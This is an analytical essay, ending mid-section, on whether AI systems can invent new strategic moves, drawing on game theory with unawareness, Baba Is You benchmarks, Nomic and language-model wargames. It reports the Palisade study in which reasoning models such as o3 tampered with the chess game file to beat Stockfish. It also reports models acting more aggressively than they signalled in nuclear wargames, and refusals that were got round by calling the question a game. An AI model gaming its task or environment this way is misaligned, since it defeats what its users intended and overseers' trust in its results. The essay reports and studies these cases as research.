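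The case for a pause is better than it first looks. Defenders already know to adopt the new standards, and they can do so without knowing the details of the weaknesses, which an attacker needs. If finding those details takes a great deal of computing power, secrecy could give defenders more time, as it might have delayed the Soviet bomb if there had been no spies.

But it is too late to hide the idea, as Frisch and Peierls had hoped to, because every government learned from the December warning that there was something to find. A long pause would also leave the new standards less well tested. Researchers found the flaw in HAWK before anyone depended on it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, because the replacement methods are still under review. A short delay in publishing details, while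 research on the new methods continues, would address most of both sides' concerns. Even a quick change of standards can't protect messages that an enemy has already copied.

### New moves or a new domain?

The break-ins at Zero Energy were new moves in a known domain. They were new because they were not on the designers' list. The designers had tried to leave no way in, but the software allowed the break-ins, much as the rules of Go allowed AlphaGo's famous move. The attacks that the British agency has seen in the wild are not new moves, but if their price fell far enough, they could still change who can afford to fight.

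The cryptographic weaknesses come closer to changing the rules. Banks, armies and courts have treated certain codes as unbreakable in practice, and planned around them almost as if they were physical barriers. If AI can break one of these codes, it was secure only because people didn't know how to break it. But an attacker would still have to work through computer networks and obtain the messages, so this would be a large change within the existing domain rather than the opening of a new one.

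AI may have made progress here early because computers can test ideas quickly and exactly. Cryptography Engineering (2026), Green's blog, points out that anyone can check the attack on the weaker version of HAWK by running it for a few hours, although subtler results need formal proofs and expert readers. A model can therefore try thousands of ideas and learn which ones work. Nobody can test a new sanction or a claim to a reef that way. But the banks that enforce sanctions and the ships that patrol reefs rely on software, so an AI that was inventive only with software could still affect both.

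## Game theory for players who have not thought of every move

In 1972 the economist George Shackle complained that game theory rules out surprise from the start, though he thought it was the most powerful element in the art of war. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper, 2021) quotes a passage in which he compared the theory's players to "a chess player of super-human intellectual range" who can foresee every possible event. Such a player can lose by choosing badly, but never by failing to think of a move.

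In a game of incomplete information, players may not know how strong their opponents are or what those opponents want. But all the players work from the same list of possibilities, and differ only in what they know about it. More recently, game theorists have built models in which players have different lists. These models deal well with one player surprising another, but explain much less about where a new move comes from.

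### Why probability zero is not enough

The obvious way to model a player who has not thought of a move is to keep the move in the game and have the player give it a probability of zero. The player will then mostly act as if the move did not exist.

Giving a move probability zero is different from never having thought of it. A commander who is certain that there are no submarines nearby can say so, bet on it, and still keep a plan in case he is wrong. Standard game theory requires him to have such a plan, because a strategy states what a player would do at every point where he might have to act, including points he never expects to reach. A commander who has never conceived of a submarine has no opinion about whether one is nearby, so he can't bet on it or plan for it.

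Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved in 1998 that the standard model has no room for the second commander. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, gives a short version of the proof. Let S be the set of all possible states of the world, and let an event E be some subset of them. K(E) is the set of states in which a person knows E, U(E) is the set in which he is unaware of it, and ¬ means "not". The proof needs four assumptions:

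- He knows whatever is true in every state: K(S) = S.
- If he is unaware of E, he doesn't know E, and doesn't know that he doesn't know it: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)).
- He never knows that he is unaware of a particular event: K(U(E)) = ∅.
- If he is unaware of E, he is also unaware of being unaware of it: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).

Together they give

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(S) = ∅.

Suppose the commander is unaware of submarines. He is then also unaware of this gap in his thinking, so he doesn't know that he doesn't know about the gap. But there is no state in which he knows about the gap, so "he doesn't know about the gap" is true in every state, and in the model he knows whatever is true in every state. He would have to both know it and not know it, so U(E) must be empty, and nobody in the model is ever unaware of anything. Replacing knowledge with probabilities doesn't help, because a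 person who assigns probabilities is still certain of whatever is true in every state.

### A forest of game trees

Game theorists usually use a tree to represent a game that unfolds over time. Each fork, or node, is a point where somebody moves, each branch is an action, and each tip is an outcome with its payoffs. If a player can't tell which of several nodes she has reached, those nodes form a single information set. An ordinary game has one tree, and every player knows what it looks like.

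In 2013 Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Schipper replaced the single game tree with a forest of trees. The richest tree contains every physical move, and cutting branches from it produces the poorer ones. One tree ranks below another if all its nodes also appear in the other. When play reaches a node in the rich tree, the information set of the player who moves there may lie in a poorer tree. She then believes she is at the matching point in a smaller game, and can choose only from the actions she sees there. She also expects her view of the game to stay the same until the end, even if the next move will change it. She may believe that her opponents see a tree that is poorer still.

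Other theorists had similar ideas:

| Model | How it represents what players are aware of | How it predicts behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Rêgo | A set of games, with a rule that links each position to the game the moving player believes in | Equilibrium |
| Feinberg | A game for each player's view, for each player's view of another's view, and so on | Equilibrium |
| Heifetz, Meier and Schipper | Information sets that can lie in poorer trees | Rationalizability |

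In an equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best reply to what the others actually do. Rationalizability requires only that a player can justify her strategy by assuming that the others are rational too, and that they assume the same of her. This weaker condition suits a first encounter with an unforeseen move, since players have had no chance to learn how their opponents behave.

Foo and Schipper (2026) write in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* that all these models use the same basic idea of awareness. They prefer the forest because its information sets show what a player has in mind. The alternative is to record what she would know if she were aware of everything, and to list separately what she is aware of. Schipper compares this to Newton saying that he knows the theory of relativity but is unfortunately not aware of it. Schipper helped design the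 forest, so he is not a neutral judge. In simple cases, both approaches give the same prediction.

### The delegation example

Schipper's first example is one of these cases. Player 1 can do a job herself or delegate it to player 2, who then has three ways of doing it. Player 1 knows about two of them and has no idea that there might be a third. The payoffs below come from the 2018 version of Schipper's *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*.

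| What happens | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Is player 1 aware of it at first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 does the job herself | 1 | 7 | Yes |
| She delegates and he chooses "left" | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| She delegates and he chooses "right" | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| She delegates and he chooses "middle" | 0 | 10 | No |

Player 1 can imagine two results of delegating, and both give her more than the 1 she would get by doing the job herself, so she delegates. If she thinks about what player 2 wants, she will expect him to choose "right" and give her 5. He instead chooses "middle", which she had not thought of, and he gets 10 while she gets nothing. She now knows about "middle", so next time she does the job herself. Player 2 then gets 7, which is still more than the 6 he would have earned from "right", so he loses nothing by revealing "middle".

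Many people hire someone who knows of more options than they do. Auster and Pavoni (2024) model this kind of delegation. Their examples include procurement managers who know of more suppliers than their employers do, and financial experts who know of more investments than their clients do.

Schipper calls the delegation game self-destroying, because rational play destroys player 1's picture of it. Players are usually expected to reach an equilibrium because they play the same game many times, learn what the others do, and eventually have no reason to change. That reasoning doesn't apply here, since after one round player 1 is in a different game. She has also discovered a possibility she had not considered, which Schipper distinguishes from learning, where a player rules out possibilities she had already considered.

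### Where discovery stops

Schipper models repeated discovery as a sequence of games. After each round, every player's view grows to include whatever that player has just seen, and they play the new game. Because there are only finitely many possible views and players never lose awareness, the sequence always ends in a self-confirming game, in which nobody sees anything new. The players can then reach a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each does the best they can given their beliefs, and nothing they observe contradicts those beliefs.

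The players' beliefs can still be wrong about things that never happen. In much the same way, the US Navy remained confident for years that it could handle night torpedo attacks, because the fleet seldom practised at night.

Players can also remain unaware of moves that would help them. In Schipper's second example, player 1 has an extra action that player 2 doesn't know about, and she can use it only after he chooses "left". He chooses "middle" in the first round, as before, and she stops delegating. He therefore never sees her extra action, although both of them would do best if he chose "left" and she used it. She would like to tell him about it, but she has no way to do so in the game.

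If player 2 had chosen "left" by mistake in the first round, he would have discovered her extra action and kept choosing "left". So an irrational move can lead to a better result for both players than rational play ever would. Experiments that look wasteful can be worthwhile, though the example doesn't show how often.

A player may also reveal an option on purpose. In another of Schipper's examples, two players want to coordinate but disagree about which of two plans to follow. Player 2 doesn't know that player 1 can also walk away, which would give player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 nothing. Player 1 walks away in the first round to show that he can. When he stays in the second round, player 2 reasons that he must be aiming for more than the guaranteed 2 he turned down, and goes along with player 1's plan. Governments face a similar choice with a new weapon. Keeping it secret may help them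 win a battle, but the weapon can't deter anyone until others know about it.

### The fall of France as a hypergame

In a hypergame, which Peter Bennett introduced in 1977, players may be wrong about one another's options or preferences, or even about who is taking part, whereas players in Schipper's forest can only be unaware of things that exist. Bennett and Malcolm Dando applied the idea to the German attack on France in 1940, and Fraser and Hipel later reanalysed the attack. *HYPANT*, Brumley's 2003 thesis about a computer program for solving hypergames, lists the rankings he used to reproduce Fraser and Hipel's results. Each cell below gives France's ranking of the outcome, then Germany's, with 1 as the best.

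The game as France saw it:

| | Germany attacks the Maginot Line | Germany attacks in the north |
|---|---|---|
| France defends the Maginot Line | 1, 4 | 4, 1 |
| France moves north | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

The game as Germany saw it:

| | Germany attacks the Maginot Line | Germany attacks in the north | Germany attacks through the Ardennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| France defends the Maginot Line | 1, 6 | 6, 2 | 4, 3 |
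| France moves north | 2, 5 | 3, 4 | 5, 1 |

In the French version, Germany does better by attacking in the north whatever France does, so France should move north to meet the attack. Bennett and Dando concluded that the French plan was faultless for the game the French thought they were playing. The Germans knew that the French had not allowed for an attack through the Ardennes, so they could predict the move north and choose their best reply. Germany got its favourite outcome, and France got its second worst.

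If the French had thought of every move, no outcome in the model would have been stable in the usual sense. If France moves north, Germany prefers to attack through the Ardennes. France would then rather defend the Maginot Line, Germany would rather attack in the north, and France would rather move north again. Fraser and Hipel used a looser test, which counts an outcome as stable if any player who tried to improve on it would provoke a reply that left that player no better off. Two outcomes pass, and Germany attacks through the Ardennes in both. In the model, full awareness would thus have given France its fourth choice at best, instead of its fifth.

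This is hard to believe, probably because the modellers gave France only two options. General Gamelin could also have kept the Seventh Army in reserve near Reims. The modellers were working about forty years later and knew how the campaign had ended, but they still left out this move, one of the moves that might have saved France.

The model also exaggerates French ignorance, since Brumley writes that the French had dismissed the Ardennes attack as infeasible. They were closer to the commander who gives submarines a probability of zero than to the one who has never conceived of them. Brumley ran into the same distinction while programming. His program at first left out any option that a player didn't know about, which made it hard to compare the two sides' games. He solved this by marking such options with a question mark, whereas a 0 meant that the player knew of the option and had not taken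 it.

Fraser and Hipel's hypergame of the 1944 Normandy landings shows that a player can be surprised by a move it knew was possible. Both sides knew that the Allies could land at Normandy or Calais. The Allies misled the Germans about which they preferred, so they gained surprise without changing the rules.

### Suspecting that something is missing

Players can suspect that there are moves they have not thought of, even though they cannot list them. Game theorists model this awareness of one's own unawareness by adding a placeholder action, with a name such as "something", to the player's game tree. Its payoff is the player's guess at what it would be worth.

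Schipper uses the placeholder to explain why people experiment. In his example, two players have the same interests. One of them can stop at once, which gives each player 4, or go on to a stage where the safest choice seems to give each player 3. If he thinks he knows every move, he has no reason to go on. But if he suspects that the other player could do "something" good after that choice, he may go on to find out.

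The same method can support caution. In the delegation example, suppose player 1 suspects that player 2 has an option she doesn't know about. She thinks he will use it with probability *p*, giving her a payoff of *x*, and otherwise she expects 5. Delegating is then worth 5(1 − *p*) + *px*, compared with 1 for doing the job herself, so she should delegate only if *p* is less than 4/(5 − *x*). This threshold is 80 per cent if the worst she can imagine is getting nothing, and 16 per cent if she fears losing 20.

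Whether to explore or hold back therefore depends partly on who has the unknown move. A partner with the same interests would use it only if it helped both players. An enemy would use it for its own benefit, which in war usually harms the player. But the theory doesn't provide a way to work out *p* or *x*. Schipper takes the payoffs of imaginary actions as given and doesn't explain how people arrive at them, so a nervous general and a confident one can choose differently and both claim to be following the model.

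A cautious player can keep resources that would be useful against many moves. An army in reserve near Reims could have responded to an attack that nobody had thought of, although it would have been missing from Belgium if the main attack had come there.

### What the analyst has to know already

The forest needs a richest tree, containing every move that anyone might discover. Foo and Schipper acknowledge that this implies an objective set of rules behind the players' partial views. The analyst has to draw that tree, so these models restore surprise only for the players. Schipper describes the whole sequence of discoveries as a convenient model for the analyst. He says it would be absurd to have the players choose the best route through it, because they would already have to know everything there was to discover.

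A more serious limit is that no player in these examples invents a move. Player 2 has "middle" from the start, and player 1 discovers it by watching him use it. The theory therefore describes the effects of a new move much better than its origin. It could describe Iran's position after 2006, when Iran had prepared for trade sanctions and then found foreign banks refusing to do business with it, but not how Stuart Levey, at a breakfast in Bahrain, thought of using the banks. Even the placeholder leads only to moves that the analyst has already put in the tree.

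Schipper's models also assume that a player who sees a new action knows by the end of the game what it was worth to her. He admits this is sometimes unrealistic, since Röntgen did not immediately realise that the X-rays he had discovered could be harmful. For years, American naval officers likewise valued aircraft mainly for helping battleships aim. The assumption also excludes winning strategies that an observer could watch without realising that they win.

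The models can still help a planner who doesn't know what the next invention will be. She can give the enemy an unnamed move, vary the damage it does, and see which of her own plans would still work. She would learn how much damage a surprise might do, but not how likely the enemy is to find one. In these models, a more inventive AI is a player whose game tree includes more of the possible moves than its opponents' trees do. Analysts can estimate how much this helps the AI in a particular game, but they have to assume the larger tree from the start, so the models don't show whether it came from intelligence, long experience or luck.

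## AI systems in games whose rules can be rewritten

Game theory can describe what happens when a player meets a move it had not thought of, but only experiments can show whether an AI system would invent such a move. Researchers have tested this with a puzzle whose rules the player can rearrange, a chess match on a computer the player can tamper with, and games about making laws. AI systems have changed or got round the rules in some of these tests, but it is harder to judge how much invention that took.

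### Baba Is You

In Baba Is You, a puzzle game by Arvi Teikari, the rules are made of word blocks that the player can push around the board. As *Code over Words* (2026) explains, a rule takes effect when three blocks line up, such as WALL, IS and STOP. Breaking up WALL IS STOP lets the player walk through walls. Forming ROCK IS YOU lets the player control a rock instead of Baba, the small white animal they usually move.

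In the game's second level, a wall surrounds Baba, and no complete rule defines how to win. The player first pushes one word of WALL IS STOP out of line and walks out through the wall. She can then form FLAG IS WIN and touch the flag, or form WALL IS WIN and touch the wall. In a later level, skulls surround the flag, and the player can't break the rule that makes them deadly. But a few pieces of wall lie beyond the skulls, so she forms WALL IS YOU, which lets her control the wall pieces, and moves one to the flag.

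*Baba Is AI* (Cloos, Jens and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 1.5, leading models of the time, on pictures of levels from a simplified version of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. After seeing ten solved examples, the models had to list the steps to win, such as breaking "wall is stop", making "door is win" and going to the door, but did not have to make the moves. GPT-4o made no mistakes on simple levels where it had to find the winning object and ignore an irrelevant one. On the hardest levels, which looked alike but needed different combinations of rule changes, the three models got only 15 to 20 per cent right. Some of their plans relied on objects that were not there.

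Models still struggled with *Baba Is You* in mid-2025. In *Orak* (2025), a set of tests based on video games, most models could break WALL IS STOP but not build a winning rule, and they seem to have broken it largely by accident. Others had a sound plan but got the rules for pushing wrong. In *Baba is Eval* (2025), Claude 4 could reliably solve only the opening level, which takes eight presses of the "right" key. *Baba is LLM* (2025) relates the game to the distinction philosophers draw between mentioning a word and using it. A block marked WALL is only an object to push until it becomes part of a sentence, and then it helps set the rules for every wall on the board.

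Progress was much faster in 2026. In May, *Baba is Agent* (2026) tested models on the game's first stage. In July, Migdał and Grabowski tested models on the harder second stage in *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In August, Migdał (2026) added newer models in *Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

| Test | Stage of the game | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| *Baba is Eval*, July 2025 | First (8 levels) | Claude 4: 1 reliably |
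| *Baba is Agent*, May 2026 | First (8 levels) | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 8; GPT-5.5: 7; Claude Opus 4.7: 5 |
| Migdał and Grabowski, July 2026 | Second (14 levels) | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: 13 each |
| Migdał, August 2026 | Second (15 levels) | Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash: 14 each |

The August table includes one more level than the July article, but in both, the only level the best models have not solved is a bonus level called Sunken Temple. Gemini 3.7 Flash spent four hours on it and failed. The model's predecessor had solved only six levels of the stage, although the testers stopped most of its other runs to save money.

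For a human comparison, Migdał and Grabowski timed a recording of Vinny, who plays games for an online audience, playing the game on its release day. He solved most of the second-stage levels in under three minutes each. Overall he was about four times as fast as Fable 5 and thirteen times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol, and he also solved Sunken Temple. He had the advantage of playing the levels in order and could learn from each, while the models started every level from scratch. The models, however, had practically no time limit. One player is also a small sample.

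People have published solutions to the game, so a model might have remembered them instead of working them out. Migdał and Grabowski used Fable 5 to search 522 winning runs for signs of this. They found only one run in which the model had recalled a walkthrough, and it was for the wrong level. Models often recognised the game, and Gemini 3.5 Flash once confidently applied another level's solution and failed. Migdał and Grabowski tested more models in *Kimi K3 is Open, Opus 5 is Good* and again found no sign that the models knew the answers.

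These runs also offer some evidence on whether finding a rule change depends more on reasoning or on trial and error. In several runs, Claude models tried to solve a whole level by reasoning, without making a move, and Fable 5's attempt at Sunken Temple ended that way. GPT-5.5 Pro struggled with levels that other leading models could solve, and the testers concluded that trying things quickly works better than overthinking. But Gemini 3.5 Flash, which averaged 111 turns per attempt on the first stage, cost 2.4 times as much as Fable 5 and succeeded in fewer of its attempts. The best models used some of both approaches. Testing an idea carries little risk in this game because the player can undo any move. Moves in a real conflict are harder to undo, since a country whose reserves were frozen will remember it even after they are released.

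Newer models have done well on a related test, ARC-AGI-3, in which a player must work out a game's unstated rules and goal by playing it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. Its score depended heavily on the software connecting it to the games. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that it scored 62.7 per cent with the standard version and nearly full marks with a custom one. These games test how quickly a player learns hidden rules, whereas in Baba Is You the rules are visible and the player must work out which to change.

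Baba Is You is still a modelled game, because the designer put every word on the board and made sure that some combination of them wins. In the version by Cloos and colleagues, five objects and three properties allow only fifteen rules of the form "wall is stop", so a program could check them all. Pushing a word is a legal move, like moving a knight in chess, and there is no opponent to push it back. A model that solves these levels has learned not to treat a familiar rule as fixed, but it has not had to supply a word that was missing from the board.

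### Tampering with a chess match

*Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, by Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, reports an experiment by Palisade Research, a Berkeley group that studies risky behaviour in AI systems. The researchers told language models to win a game of chess against Stockfish, which none of the models they tested could beat by ordinary play. They did not give the models a list of rule changes. Each model played Black and entered its moves through a command line, which also gave it access to other files on the computer. Some models altered the game's record or found another way around ordinary play.

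The researchers were most interested in reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The researchers themselves read and labelled every run by these models, and used an AI judge to label runs by other models.

| Model | Runs with attempted tampering, standard instructions |
|---|---|
| o3 | 88 per cent |
| o1-preview | 36 per cent of 123 runs |
| o1 and o3-mini | none |
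| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | none |

DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, also tampered often. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to tamper consistently once the researchers added lines stressing the engine's strength. o3 won some games, all by tampering.

At first the researchers suspected that more capable models tampered more. The results for o1 and o3-mini did not fit that pattern, perhaps because OpenAI had trained them not to tamper. o3-mini also had trouble using the software at all, so its lack of tampering is weak evidence about its intentions. o1-preview tampered in dozens of earlier runs that the researchers failed to record, but did so less regularly after late December 2024, possibly because OpenAI had updated it.

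Critics argued that the task invited the behaviour. The models were told to "take a look around" and beat a powerful engine, but not that the point was to play good chess. Editing a game file is cheating in a tournament, but programmers do it routinely when testing a chess program. Few people would call someone a cheat for editing the file if beating the engine were the only way out of a locked room.

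Defenders of the study replied that nearly everyone who asks for a game of chess wants the normal rules, that the models know those rules, and that several models followed them under the same instructions. They also said the result didn't depend on bad motives, since nobody thinks the boat-racing program that circled its targets was malicious.

Bondarenko and colleagues tested part of the objection by changing the instructions. When they stopped calling the engine powerful, o3 tampered less often but did not stop. When they removed the invitation to look around, it used a different method more often. But none of their four sets of instructions told the models to keep to the rules of chess, so the critics are right that the study can't show how far to trust these models elsewhere.

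The dispute matters less for judging inventiveness, because the trick does not seem to have been hard to think of. When the researchers described the task to several chat assistants and asked what an AI agent would do, the assistants came up with most of the methods the agents had used. One of these assistants was o1, which never tampered when playing. The differences between the models therefore probably reflect what they were willing to do and how they read the instructions, more than what they could think of.

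Stockfish was also an unusually defenseless opponent, because it responds to moves but cannot detect or reject a change to the board itself. There was no arbiter to restore the position, as FIDE's Laws require after an illegal move. In a real game between people, a player has many more ways to win, but the opponent also has more ways to respond.

### Nomic and AI lawmakers

The philosopher Peter Suber invented Nomic, a game in which changing the rules is part of play, in 1982 to explore how laws can change themselves. On each turn a player proposes a rule change, everyone votes on it, and the player then rolls a die for points. The first to reach 100 points wins, unless the players have changed that rule. Proposals need a unanimous vote at first and only a majority later, but players can change the voting rules too. A player who is far behind might propose that the lowest score wins. If rule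 changes make it impossible to decide whether a move is legal, the first player unable to complete a turn wins.

*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) describes an experiment in which ten freely available language models proposed and voted on laws, as players do with rules in Nomic. The models were given four dilemmas about AI, including a collision involving a self-driving car and the ownership of a symphony composed by AI. In each of five rounds, every model proposed a law, argued for it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. A winning proposal earned 10 points and a tie earned 5. Some groups contained all ten models, and others contained five copies of the same model.

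The mixed groups played 120 rounds, of which 90 had a clear winner. If the models had been equally persuasive, each would have won about nine. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 and Llama2 won 16, while Llama3 and Gemma3 won one each, a spread far too wide to be due to chance. How often a model voted for itself doesn't explain how often it won, since Llama3 did so in 44 per cent of rounds and Gemma3 in only 3 per cent, yet both finished last.

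Hota and Jokinen also measured how often a model voted for another that had voted for it in the previous round. This happened 16 per cent of the time in the mixed groups and 45 per cent among copies. They attribute the difference to the mix of models, but the mixed groups were also twice as large. A model voting at random would return a vote about 10 per cent of the time in a group of ten and 20 per cent in a group of five. Both measured rates are higher than chance, so the models did seem to reward support, but part of the gap comes from group size. Group size also affects the finding that copies voted for themselves more often.

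The models' arguments for their laws were mostly about fairness and legality. Hota and Jokinen did not check whether the proposals were different or just repeated the same few ideas in new words, and no legal experts graded them. A win therefore shows that other models preferred a proposal, not necessarily that it was a good law. The models were also small and much weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

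Unlike Baba Is You and the chess match, NomicLaw has opponents who respond. Like Senator Magnuson, a model needs votes from others who have their own proposals. But NomicLaw leaves out Suber's main idea. The laws concern imaginary cars and symphonies, and passing one doesn't change the rules of the next round. No model can propose that a tie should earn 20 points, or that DeepSeek-R1 should lose its vote, because the researchers fixed the scoring and voting.

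Softmax's *Nomic Fable*, an online league, is closer to the original. Three AI players take turns proposing rule changes, which they debate and pass by majority vote. A language model judges the game, applying the whole rulebook every turn. Players initially need 40 points to win, but they can amend that number. Under the starting rules, a randomly chosen player receives the roll of a twelve-sided die each turn, worth 6.5 points on average, while a player who gets a proposal passed receives the roll of a six-sided die, worth 3.5 on average. Luck therefore matters more than passing proposals until the players agree to change those rules.

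Here the opponents respond, and nobody has listed the possible rules in advance. A new rule is still limited to what the judge can express in the game's records. Softmax has run thousands of rounds and ranks the players, but the ranking doesn't show whether the top players invent better rules or are better at winning votes. It would be useful to compare how the same players do under rules they can vote on but did not write.

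## Language models in open-ended wargames

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players make decisions and deal with the consequences. In an open-ended wargame, players may propose any action in words, and a referee, or adjudicator, decides what happens. A player could propose freezing a central bank's reserves or taking a dispute over reefs to arbitration, even if the designers had never thought of it. This should make open-ended wargames a better test of strategic inventiveness than Baba Is You. But most studies of language models in wargames have given the models a fixed list of moves. The few studies that allowed any action have rarely checked whether the models' ideas were new or would have worked.

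### Who may propose a move, and who judges it

*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 studies of AI in wargames. Earlier writers had placed wargames on a single scale from analytical to creative. The paper splits this scale into two questions, whether players may propose moves that are not on a list and whether the referee may use judgement, which together give four types of game.

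| | Referee follows fixed rules | Referee uses judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses from a list | Chess, Go, the original Prussian Kriegsspiel | Free Kriegsspiel, in which an umpire decides what happens when units meet |
| Player may use free language | Diplomacy | Matrix games, Model United Nations, Dungeons & Dragons |

In a matrix game, a player states an action and argues for why it would succeed. In Diplomacy, a board game about the European powers, players can tell one another any lie, but they can't invent a new weapon because the rules recognise only a few orders to armies and fleets. Only open-ended games, such as matrix games, let a player change the contest itself. Matlin and colleagues found that few researchers had tried to automate these games, because until recently no computer could read an arbitrary proposal and write a sensible result.

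### Payne's nuclear crises

The most detailed study with a fixed list of actions is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), which is about nuclear war. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios ranged from a test of an alliance to a government's fight for survival.

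On each turn, a model wrote an assessment of the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The opponent made its choices at the same time. The signal and action both came from a ladder of 30 options, adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

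| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | All wins against other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 signalled restraint and acted with restraint, and its opponents learned to exploit this. With a deadline, it escalated sharply when it was about to lose. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and treated GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

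Claude deceived its opponents in a different way. Its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of the ladder, but at the middle levels 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. The other models had a record of this but did not adapt.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war happened only three times, twice because of the accident rule and once because Gemini chose it. Nuclear threats seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions that Payne could follow up.

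Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender. No model chose one in any game, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action a model took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of all choices. Payne suggests that training may have made it hard for the models to give way, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

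The percentages make the differences between the models look more certain than they are. GPT-5.2 played only four games without a deadline. Payne also points out that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios might explain part of the change.

### What a fixed list can and cannot reveal

A fixed list of options works well for studying deception and escalation. Because signals and actions came from the same ladder, Payne could count how often they differed and by how much. The list also makes the absence of concessions informative, because the models were shown those options every turn and didn't choose them. If players wrote their own proposals, nobody could tell whether they had rejected a concession or never thought of one.

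A fixed list of actions can't record a move that a model invents. If a model had thought of calling its blockade a quarantine, as Kennedy did, it would have had to pick the closest description on the ladder, and the program would have ignored the new name. GPT-5.2's late attacks surprised its opponents, but the opponents knew such attacks were possible, just as the Germans knew before the Normandy landings that such a landing was possible.

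*Human vs. Machine* (2024), an early study, compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the scenario. The models also failed to allow for differences between opponents.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and with students. Each group of students played a country or organisation, usually over two rounds, and chose one economic, one security and one political action from lists that political science instructors had written. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, then chose from the same lists and explained their choices. Using the same lists makes it easy to check how often a model agrees with people. But if the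 best response to a trade war wasn't listed, neither the students nor the models could show that they had thought of it.

Wargames with fixed rules produce a clear score, but nobody has an equally simple way to score an idea the rules don't list. In *WGSR-Bench* (2025), which uses fixed rules, a language-model agent's average win rate against demonstration opponents ranged from 5 to 65 per cent, depending on the scenario.

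### Do the models escalate, or do the games?

Payne's results led to headlines about bloodthirsty AI. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) call his work thoughtful but object to the conclusions others drew from it. They argue that wargames exist to study how people decide under pressure, so games between language models provide evidence only about language models. Payne largely agrees, since he presents his results as a study of how machines reason.

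Panda and Reddie also suggest why the models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and few authors have written about how to accept defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials' private doubts are seldom published. Training data drawn from this material would contain far more arguments for standing firm than for backing down.

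League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, offer a different explanation. They work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and simulated their own crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The models could propose any move and set their own aims. In the first version, the two sides staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, League and Dawson gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and it used nuclear weapons.

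League and Dawson suspect that the objective causes the escalation more than the model does, but they played each version only a few times. Unlike Payne's game, theirs had no list of moves and, at first, no assigned goal, and they admit they can't tell which difference mattered. They propose playing a few hundred games with a single model, changing one feature at a time. That would be cheap enough that somebody should do it soon.

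Other studies give reasons to take their suspicion seriously. *Age of LLM* (2026), about a strategy game for language models, first reported a "failure of deterrence" but withdrew the claim after finding that the game's rules, which kept missile launches secret, explained most of the effect. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a game in which human players escalated a crisis over Taiwan while the AI played defensively.

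Presenting a decision as a game can also change a model's answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models took part once the researchers described the decision as a move in an academic game. A model's willingness to use nuclear weapons in a simulation is therefore weak evidence of what it would advise in a real crisis, although an official could describe a real crisis to it in game-like terms.

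Cohen (2026) makes the broadest criticism in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubting that a language model will ever play a matrix game as a professional does. Models bear no grudges against the other players, do not forget things as people do, and may misunderstand the purpose of the game. This is a good argument against using models as stand-ins for human leaders, but a weaker one against using them to look for new moves, because a player who thinks differently from the people at the table may notice something they have missed.

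### When players can propose anything

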